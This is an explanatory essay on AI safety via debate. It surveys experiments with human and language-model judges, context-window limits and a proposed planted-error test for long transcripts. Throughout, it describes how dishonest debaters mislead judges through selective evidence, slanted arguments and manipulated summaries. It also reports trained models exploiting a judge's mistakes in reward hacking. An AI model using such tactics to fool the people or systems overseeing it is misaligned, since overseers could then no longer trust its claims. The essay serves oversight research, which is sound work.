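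A third model that writes the summary isn't rewarded for either side winning, but it isn't penalized for mistakes either. The debaters should therefore be able to challenge its summary in the same way as Alice's. They may also try to manipulate the model. If Alice can run the same model, she can privately test different phrasings until one makes the summary omit an inconvenient qualification. If the model is also the judge, it may repeat the errors it made when writing the summary.

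## Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

A judge who can check any line of a long record still depends on the debaters to pick the lines worth reading. Researchers have tested this arrangement with real judges since 2018. In the simplest tests, the debaters see all the evidence, the judge sees only the pieces they reveal, and software ensures that each piece is genuine.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

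Irving and colleagues ran the first test on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one image classifier to name a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (pixels containing some handwriting) and another to do so from four. The six-pixel classifier was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel classifier 48.2%. These classifiers served as the judges.

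Both debaters see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time until the judge has six (or four). The judge gives every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins, regardless of how the other eight digits score.

A debater can't lie about the value of a revealed pixel, because the debater chooses only the pixel's position and the game copies the value from the image. A dishonest debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal, for example the parts of a 4 that look the same in a 9. Debate needs some guarantee of this kind. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

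| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar names one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the honest debater beats all nine false digits. A judge who tossed a coin in each debate would get only one image in 512 right. In the middle column, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can hint at an 8 and still win when the judge picks a 3. With four pixels, that freedom removes most of the benefit of debate. Alice gained the same kind of advantage in the formula game by changing her story about z.

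In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. The rule prevents an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank where an 8 has a stroke.

"AI safety via debate" also describes a game for people, in which a judge decides whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right. The possibility of a single check can therefore deter false claims throughout the debate, much as it does when a debater points to the error in an argument. The honest debater usually won in informal play, but the researchers ran no formal experiment.

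### Stories the judge may not read

Later tests used stories from the QuALITY data set, which pairs long texts with questions that people tend to get wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right when they have time to read it. The debaters read the story, a piece of old science fiction, and the judge does not.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, acted as both debaters and judges. The stories they debated averaged 27,700 characters. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that judges knew they were exact. Judges decided when to stop and lost points for each extra round. They stopped after 2.7 rounds on average, having seen about 3.5% of the story, and were right 84% of the time.

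The baseline was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges in consultancies with human advisers were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate was no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

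Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges were 21 people and several language models.

| Judge and speakers | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
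|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

A quotation tool searches the story for the exact words a debater has quoted and marks them as verified if it finds them. This lets the judge check quotations against a text it cannot hold in memory. The tool does the same job as the hash proofs in the previous section, except that the judge trusts the experimenters' software instead of a fingerprint.

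Khan and colleagues measured how much the tool matters by removing parts of the debate. Compared with debates that allowed both argument and quotation, model judges did worse when debaters could only argue and better when debaters could only quote. Free argument therefore helped the liar more than the honest debater. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

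A verified quotation can still mislead out of context, and a single adviser has no opponent to supply that context. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the adviser hid the key evidence and the judge couldn't draw it out. In the debates that people judged wrongly, the most common problem, at 67%, was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, like the blank space that would have disproved an 8.

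In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to three sets of questions about hidden articles, with four language models as judges and three rounds of debate. Every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone without the article, but every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article. On questions with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and general knowledge, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

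A single adviser is a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a stricter one, double consultancy, which earlier work on training debaters found to be the strongest baseline it tried. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two speakers never reply to each other.

### People who already have an opinion

People judging the science-fiction stories had no prior view of the answer, but more recent studies have used questions on which people do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. When a single adviser disagreed with the judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Mainstream judges'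 accuracy fell the most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, so the adviser was talking people out of correct beliefs.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on 100 questions about little-known science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to choose a wrong answer about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

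Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from only 92 judges, so 57.6% is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing. Because the judges started below 50%, a debate that only made them less confident and left them guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points.

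This debate had no hidden text and no quotation tool. The debaters drew on what they had learned in training, and the judge couldn't look anything up. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it. This may partly explain why judges were right 88% of the time in the hidden-story debates but only 57.6% here, though the questions, debaters and participants also differed.

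Confidence was also a weaker guide to accuracy than in the hidden-story debates. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy reached 75%, but they discarded almost three quarters of the judgments. In the hidden-story debates, keeping only judgments with at least 75% confidence gave 94% accuracy and retained 65% of the judgments.

Confidence-weighted voting among judges raised accuracy after the debate in both studies, to 65.3% on the science questions and to between 95% and 98% on the stories. Letting the judges discuss the science questions with one another did not raise accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

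### True facts, slanted arguments

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debaters can mislead a judge without inventing evidence. It uses detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accuses the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and the judge reads only the debate. Over six turns, each side presents facts from the story that favour its case, then makes its accusation, then replies to the other side. The instructions forbid made-up facts, and the replies may not introduce new evidence.

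The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques:

- making the judge fix on an early piece of information (anchoring)
- using logical fallacies
- using jargon
- making the argument longer

They did this for the side accusing the culprit in some debates and for the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving the technique from one side to the other changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to show that any one of them works.

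Inattention is an unlikely explanation. Judges had to keep each turn on the screen for a minimum time, and the researchers excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story. The average judge presumably paid more attention than a tired judge would in practice, but could still be swayed by slanted arguments.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models towards the slanted side and none away from it. This selected for techniques that already seemed to work, but training a debater to win would do the same.

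A quotation tool would not have prevented this, because the facts were already true. The difficulty is the same as with a misleading summary.

### Language models as judges

When language models judged the same science debates as people, Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate. The larger models already knew most of the answers. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A 600-word debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give.

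The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic before the debate. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had moved further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to know what this implies for a model's real beliefs, because a model told to believe something may just be following instructions.

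Debate can also fail because the judge doesn't check the evidence it has. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let their judges see all the evidence. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

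Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as if it were evidence. Being able to reread everything helps a judge little if they rely on a confident opinion in the transcript instead of checking.

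Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much evidence a model judge needs on tasks without debate. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to a price range in the first passage.

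On a benchmark of similar cases, three judges scored between 57% and 59% without the sources, where chance is 50%, and between 78% and 80% with them. The cheapest judge with the sources beat the most expensive one without them. When judges saw only the 11% of the source text most relevant to the claims, they found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text.

This supports the basic idea of the hidden-story debates, in which judges did well after seeing only 3.5% of the text. But in those debates, one of the people choosing the passages wanted the judge to get the answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a plausible but irrelevant document of the same length as the source raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

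Judges also have to stay reliable while debaters learn what works on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a weaker model's verdicts. Without debate, the trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the trained model reached a higher peak accuracy. They warn that unless the training constrains both the model and the critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

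### Short transcripts

In all of these experiments the judge lacked most of the evidence but could easily take in the debate. Debates ran to about 1,000 words for the student debaters, at most 900 for GPT-4-Turbo and at most 600 for the science questions. The student debaters' judges also had a panel listing every quotation in story order, so they didn't have to remember them. No debater had the chance to contradict an earlier statement after the judge had forgotten it. The experiments are therefore closest to the judge who rereads a few places in a long record, and don't test the judge who hears a debate once.

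These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of the number of rounds, which gives debate its power in the theory. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Model judges of the story debates did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after that. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the replies had no measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Human judges may benefit more from extra rounds. The student judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the cases they got wrong, and 44% of the judges surveyed in the GPT-4-Turbo study wanted more than three rounds.

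The extra rounds served little purpose in these short debates, because debaters don't need to keep halving a dispute that one good quotation can settle. To test the theorem's mechanism, researchers would need questions that debaters can settle only by narrowing the dispute many times.

Reading time could then become a problem. People in the GPT-4-Turbo study spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or over nine minutes each, although 900 words take about four minutes to read. Judges missed arguments even in debates of this length. Michael and colleagues attribute 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates (about 6% of all human debates) partly to judges who overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. The same kind of inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in the GPT-4-Turbo debates (about 3% of all GPT-4-Turbo debates).

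If the risk of such a mistake were the same and independent for every thousand words, a judge would have a 46% to 71% chance of making at least one in a 20,000-word debate. The real chance could be lower, because a later round may repeat the point the judge missed, or higher, because people tire.

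## Language-model judges with bounded context windows

The debates in the experiments above ran to about a thousand words, and current language models can process hundreds of times that much text at once. A much longer debate would exceed this limit, called the context window. A language model's weights don't change while it judges, so all its information about a particular debate has to be in the window. The window is therefore a fixed memory, and unlike a person's memory, it has a published size.

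### The size of the window

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens (pieces of words), of which the input can fill at most 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a similar window, which the input shares with the model's reasoning and answer, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026). Any notes the judge writes leave less room for the transcript.

Each token from a vocabulary of about 260,000 can hold 18 bits, so a window of 1,050,000 tokens holds up to 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. When S is that large, the limit on what a judge with S bits of notes can settle rules out nothing of practical interest. In the halving game, the judge holds up to three snapshots at once, so each could take up almost 800 kilobytes.

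Whether a debate fits in the judge's context window depends mostly on how much the debaters write down. The estimates below assume 500 words per speech, four tokens for every three words, and ten tokens for each step or line of code. The last row is a codebase of 20 million lines. Codebases this large exist. 杨 reports that Argon helped the Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines.

| What the judge would have to read | Tokens | Share of the 922,000-token input limit |
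|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, with one speech each per round | 13,000 | 1.4% |
| The formula game with 1,000 variables, every gate written out | 130,000 | 14% |
| A circuit with a million gates, every gate written out | 10 million | 11 times the limit |
| A codebase of 20 million lines | 200 million | 217 times the limit |

If the transcript fits in the context window, the model can refer back to any token whenever it writes a new one, so the judge can reread the transcript. If it doesn't fit, the software around the model determines whether the judge can return to old lines or sees them only once.

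### What a window can compute

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind current language models. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) proved that transformers of fixed size with a context window of order s can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve with memory of order s, for any s at least as large as the length of the input.

A computer can simulate a language model with a context window of s tokens using memory proportional to s. It stores the last s tokens, computes the next one and drops the oldest.

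For the other direction, the model has to imitate a computer. It can do this by repeatedly writing out snapshots of the computer's memory, much as Bob did for the judge with secret coins. Each new symbol depends on a few symbols about one snapshot back, so a window slightly longer than a snapshot is enough. As the model writes the new snapshot, the old one slides out of the window. Li and Wang's proof uses a Post machine, an old model of a computer whose only memory is a queue that it reads from the front and writes to at the back.

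If a model rewrites its whole memory at every step, a program that runs for a million steps with a million tokens of memory needs a trillion tokens of reasoning. That would cost $50 million at the price of $50 per million output tokens given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce this to order s^c tokens per step, where s is the memory size in tokens and c can be as small as we like if the model has enough attention heads and layers. With c = 0.1 and constant factors ignored, the same program needs about four tokens per step and costs about $200.

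The correspondence depends on several assumptions:

- The whole input fits in the window.
- The model can reason for as long as it needs to.
- Each attention head looks only at the tokens that match best, whereas a real model spreads its attention over many.
- Someone has chosen the right weights. The proof constructs them by hand, and nothing in it implies that training would find them.

If all of this holds, a judge whose window grows polynomially with the question's length can solve every problem in PSPACE without any debaters. Debate still saves this judge time, since checking one finished game is much faster than searching every line of play.

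Besides lengthening its context window, a model can handle longer inputs by being larger. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) collects results showing that, for inputs up to a fixed length, a transformer can memorise the computation and needs only a short chain of reasoning, though the model may have to be enormous.

### When the transcript outgrows the window

A deployed model's context window can't grow to fit a longer debate. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) therefore study what a fixed model with a fixed window can compute on inputs of any length. The answer depends mainly on what the surrounding software does when the window is full.

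| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | at most what a machine with fixed memory can |
| Keeps all the text in a queue, with the window at the front and new tokens joining the back | what a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| Lets the model read and write outside storage | anything a computer can |

The proof for summaries shows that a summarising model is a hear-once judge. A machine can imitate it by reading the input once, from left to right, and keeping only one window's worth of text. Such a machine can't recognise arbitrarily long palindromes or tell whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical. A summarising judge therefore can't always tell whether Alice has told the same story twice if the story is longer than its window.

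This limit concerns what happens as transcripts keep growing, and a particular debate may be well within it. A 10,000-token summary can hold up to 180,000 bits. All the moves in the 1,000-variable formula game take 1,000 bits, so a summary that listed them would lose nothing the judge needs. But the judge has to identify in advance which details matter, and in a legal or scientific debate it usually can't.

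With a queue, no text is lost, because old text eventually returns to the window. Cui and colleagues show that even a window of two tokens is enough, though the model may have to go through the entire queue many times. They also point out that the result for outside storage can be trivial, because if the software lets the model run Python programs, the system can compute anything, however weak the model is.

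### Accuracy before the window is full

The theory assumes that the model uses every token in its window perfectly. Developers test this assumption with artificial tasks of adjustable length. In MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. In GraphWalks, the window contains a network of nodes with meaningless names. Depending on the version, the model must list either a given node's "parents" (the nodes that link to it) or all nodes exactly N links away from it.

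The MRCR scores come from OpenAI's announcement and the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR (256,000–512,000 tokens, then up to 1 million) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphWalks, parents (256,000 tokens, then 1 million) | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96% | 97.5% |
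| | GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| GraphWalks, N links away (256,000 tokens, then 1 million) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% |

The best models have improved quickly and are now nearly perfect at finding information, even in the longest inputs. They are less reliable when each step depends on what they found in the previous one. This weakness matters for a judge that has to follow a definition in one round to an exception in another.

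Small error rates also add up over many look-ups. Suppose, very roughly, that the MRCR score is the chance that one look-up succeeds. If a verdict depends on three look-ups, all three would succeed 89% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 40% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. To get all 12,000 look-ups in the formula game right 99% of the time, a judge could fail only about once per 1.2 million look-ups. When Bob points to the error, the judge needs only a few look-ups, so it can tolerate a much higher failure rate.

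Accuracy on ordinary documents starts to fall much earlier. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options, the way a debate judge picks a winner. On the LongBench benchmark, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000 tokens. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder, but accuracy also fell on two benchmarks that set the length directly, at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Two general-purpose models showed the same pattern.

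All three models were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the text. Researchers have known about this "lost in the middle" effect since 2023. A ten-round debate of 13,000 tokens is within the range of lengths tested, so a debater who has to concede something would do best to concede it around round five.

Other studies from 2026 also found losses well below a million tokens:

- *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models usually checked claims less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even though the evidence was always there. The decline was uneven, and two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens.
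- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one did worse at the longer length.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several frontier models did well on simple tasks at 128,000 tokens, but that accuracy collapsed as the tasks became harder.

In the second of these studies, much of the loss came from models making things up. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. A judge that does this might agree with Bob that Alice contradicted herself when she hadn't.

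These studies mostly used older or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, so they probably overstate the problem for the best current judges. We can't easily check this for the newest Claude models, because Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has only one long-context result. On a test of rebuilding programs, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks in sessions that used up to a million tokens. This is good evidence that it can do long tasks, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes with context length.

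### Longer answers and first places

Even when all the text fits in a judge's context window, irrelevant features of it can influence the verdict. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares systems that hold spoken conversations, measured a 17.3% bias towards longer responses in model judges and a 12.9% bias in people. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured whichever response came first by 4.7%, while people showed almost no preference for either position.

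*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) showed judges the same two long texts in both orders and counted how often they chose the text in the same position both times, and so contradicted themselves. GPT-5.2 did this on 55.6% of the pairs in one data set, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Equal word limits deal with the bias towards length, at least when both debaters use their full allowance. Order is harder to fix in a debate than in a comparison of two essays. We can run the debate twice with the speaking order reversed, but we can't put Bob's reply before the statement it answers. Keeping only the verdicts that agree across both orders would also have discarded more than half of GPT-5.2's verdicts on that data set.

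On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the judge model moved scores by 10 to 25 points but left the ranking of the systems the same, according to Anthropic's June system card. This is somewhat reassuring for debate, because a debate judge only has to compare two sides.

Missed errors are more worrying. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines what model judges fail to notice in conversations between customers and a deployed transaction agent. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the real errors in model responses than people did, and asking the judge several times didn't help. In another study it cites, judges identified fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs. Overall accuracy can hide this. A judge that approves everything catches no errors, but it is right 90% of the time if 90% of the outputs are good.

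### Judging a transcript that doesn't fit

Developers can store the transcript and give the judge a tool to search it. In theory this restores the case where the judge can reread the debate, and the hidden-passage experiments suggest that a few verified quotations often suffice.

GPT-6 Astra can work this way in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows, so it can recover a test result missing from its notes. OpenAI describes this feature but doesn't report how much it helps. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as the descriptions of their environments get longer, suggests that the benefit depends on the model. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens. In longer settings, frontier models were two to three times as accurate as open-source ones, probably in part because they retrieved far more material with their tools.

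A judge with a search tool also has to know what to search for. If Alice calls a drug "safe" in round 2 and "well tolerated apart from the liver findings" in round 40, a search for "safe" won't find the second statement. Bob can solve this by giving the judge its line number.

Automatic summarising is the most common arrangement and the weakest in theory. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can omit details, such as why a fix failed. If each summary kept a given detail 95% of the time, only about 60% of details would survive ten summaries. Yet models can do very well with summaries. Claude Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the questions on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, with a budget of ten million tokens and a summary whenever its context reached 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its work on very long tasks.

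Those results don't carry over well to judging. A model that forgets a web page can visit it again, and no opponent has written the page to make the summary omit the important part. Nobody seems to have measured how well a summarising judge does when a debater tries to exploit the summaries.

A third arrangement splits the transcript among several calls to the judge. Anthropic has tested teams of agents, though on searching and programming rather than judging. On BrowseComp, ten Mythos 5 agents scored 4.2 points higher than one agent and took well under half the time, but used more tokens. When rebuilding programs, five Fable 5.1 agents reached a 60% score in half the time one agent needed.

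Splitting a transcript across judge calls should work when each step can be checked on its own, as in a circuit. A transcript of 100 million tokens can be cut into 250 parts of 400,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, one judge call per part costs $1,000. But if any two parts may contradict each other, the judge has to see every pair, which takes 31,125 calls and costs about $250,000 without discounts for repeated text.

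False alarms also accumulate. If each of the 250 calls has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an error, a sound transcript has a 92% chance of at least one false report. Another call has to check each report, which is easy if the report identifies a line.

In the last arrangement, software waits until the transcript is complete, picks steps at random, and gives the judge each one in a short, fresh prompt with the lines it depends on. The short prompts avoid both the context window limit and the loss of accuracy in long texts. The other arguments for this arrangement come from the theory of spot checks, and like any spot check, it will usually miss a lone error.

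### Can the judge pick at random itself?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software then draws one at random. When a model is asked for a random number, the probabilities it assigns to the options may not be equal. In 2024, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues reported that Llama 2 13B favoured five when asked for a random number from one to ten. Newer models may do better, but the bias towards the first position in model verdicts is a reason to check.

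One can test whether the judge chooses evenly among 100 lines by asking it 10,000 times, in separate conversations, to pick a line from 1 to 100. If it does, it will pick each line about 100 times, and nearly every count should fall between 70 and 130.

Passing a randomness test isn't enough if the software always picks the most likely token, because then the same prompt should give the same choice. The choices also have to stay evenly distributed when the prompt contains the debate, since a debater may write something that draws the judge's attention elsewhere. A random number generator outside the model avoids both problems.

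### A planted-error test

None of these studies measures how well a model judge finds one false step in a long debate. A reader with access to a current model could measure this for a few thousand dollars.

*BabelJudge* (2026) provides a useful method for testing judges. It takes a correct record of an AI agent's actions and damages it in one of nine ways, such as cutting it off halfway, adding pointless steps or changing a value that the agent passes to a tool. The judge then chooses between the two records. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the undamaged record is correct by construction. A debate judge sees only one transcript, so a test of debate judges should present each transcript on its own.

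Suppose the question is the final balance of an account after 200 transactions. Alice writes one line per transaction, such as "line 57: line 56 minus 40 is 1,315". At 20 tokens a line, this takes 4,000 tokens. To plant an error, the software changes one result and recalculates every later line from it, so only one line fails the check but the final balance is wrong. The software then adds correct calculations for other accounts, which lengthens the transcript to 32,000, 256,000 and 900,000 tokens without changing the question.

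Bob always says that there is a mistake, so his objection alone reveals nothing.

| Alice's transcript | What Bob says | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| one false line | "there is a mistake" | Bob wins | the judge missed the error |
| one false line | names the false line | Bob wins | the judge failed to check a line it was pointed to |
| no false line | "there is a mistake" | Alice wins | the judge imagined an error |
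| no false line | names a correct line | Alice wins | the judge took Bob's word |

Using 100 transcripts for each row at each of the four lengths gives 1,600 verdicts. A judge that reads the whole transcript each time would read about 480 million tokens, which cost around $4,800 at GPT-6 Astra's input price, plus the cost of its reasoning. Each percentage has a standard error of at most five points, so the test would show a large drop as transcripts get longer but not a small one. Finding errors and avoiding false alarms need separate scores, because a judge that always sided with Bob would get a perfect score on the first two rows.

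The same transcripts can then go to judges with other kinds of access:

- A judge with a look-up tool can fetch any line by number. When Bob names a line, this judge needs that line and the one before it, so its accuracy should be the same at 900,000 tokens as at 4,000. If it isn't, the model is using the tool badly.
- A judge who reads the transcript in parts and keeps a 10,000-token summary should do badly when Bob names a line only at the end, because by then the summary has probably lost it.
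- A judge who checks 50 random lines sets a baseline that we can calculate exactly. It finds the false line 25% of the time among 200 lines and 0.1% of the time among 45,000.

The position of the false line should also vary, since accuracy may dip in the middle of the transcript, and so should its distance from the lines it depends on. If line 40,000 refers to line 12, a judge reading the whole transcript has to connect two distant places, even with Bob's help.

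For the rows in which Bob names a line, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound predicts that going from 200 lines to 45,000 adds only about eight bits to what the judge has to read. If a model's accuracy falls sharply over that range even with Bob's pointer, the cause is the model's handling of long text, not the amount of information it needs.

Random placement measures how the judge does on average, but a trained Alice would look for places where the judge tends to miss errors. In a harder version, the software plants the error in 100 different places, runs the judge on each, and keeps the one the judge misses most often. Fresh runs on that transcript then show how the judge would do against a debater who had practised on a copy of the judge.
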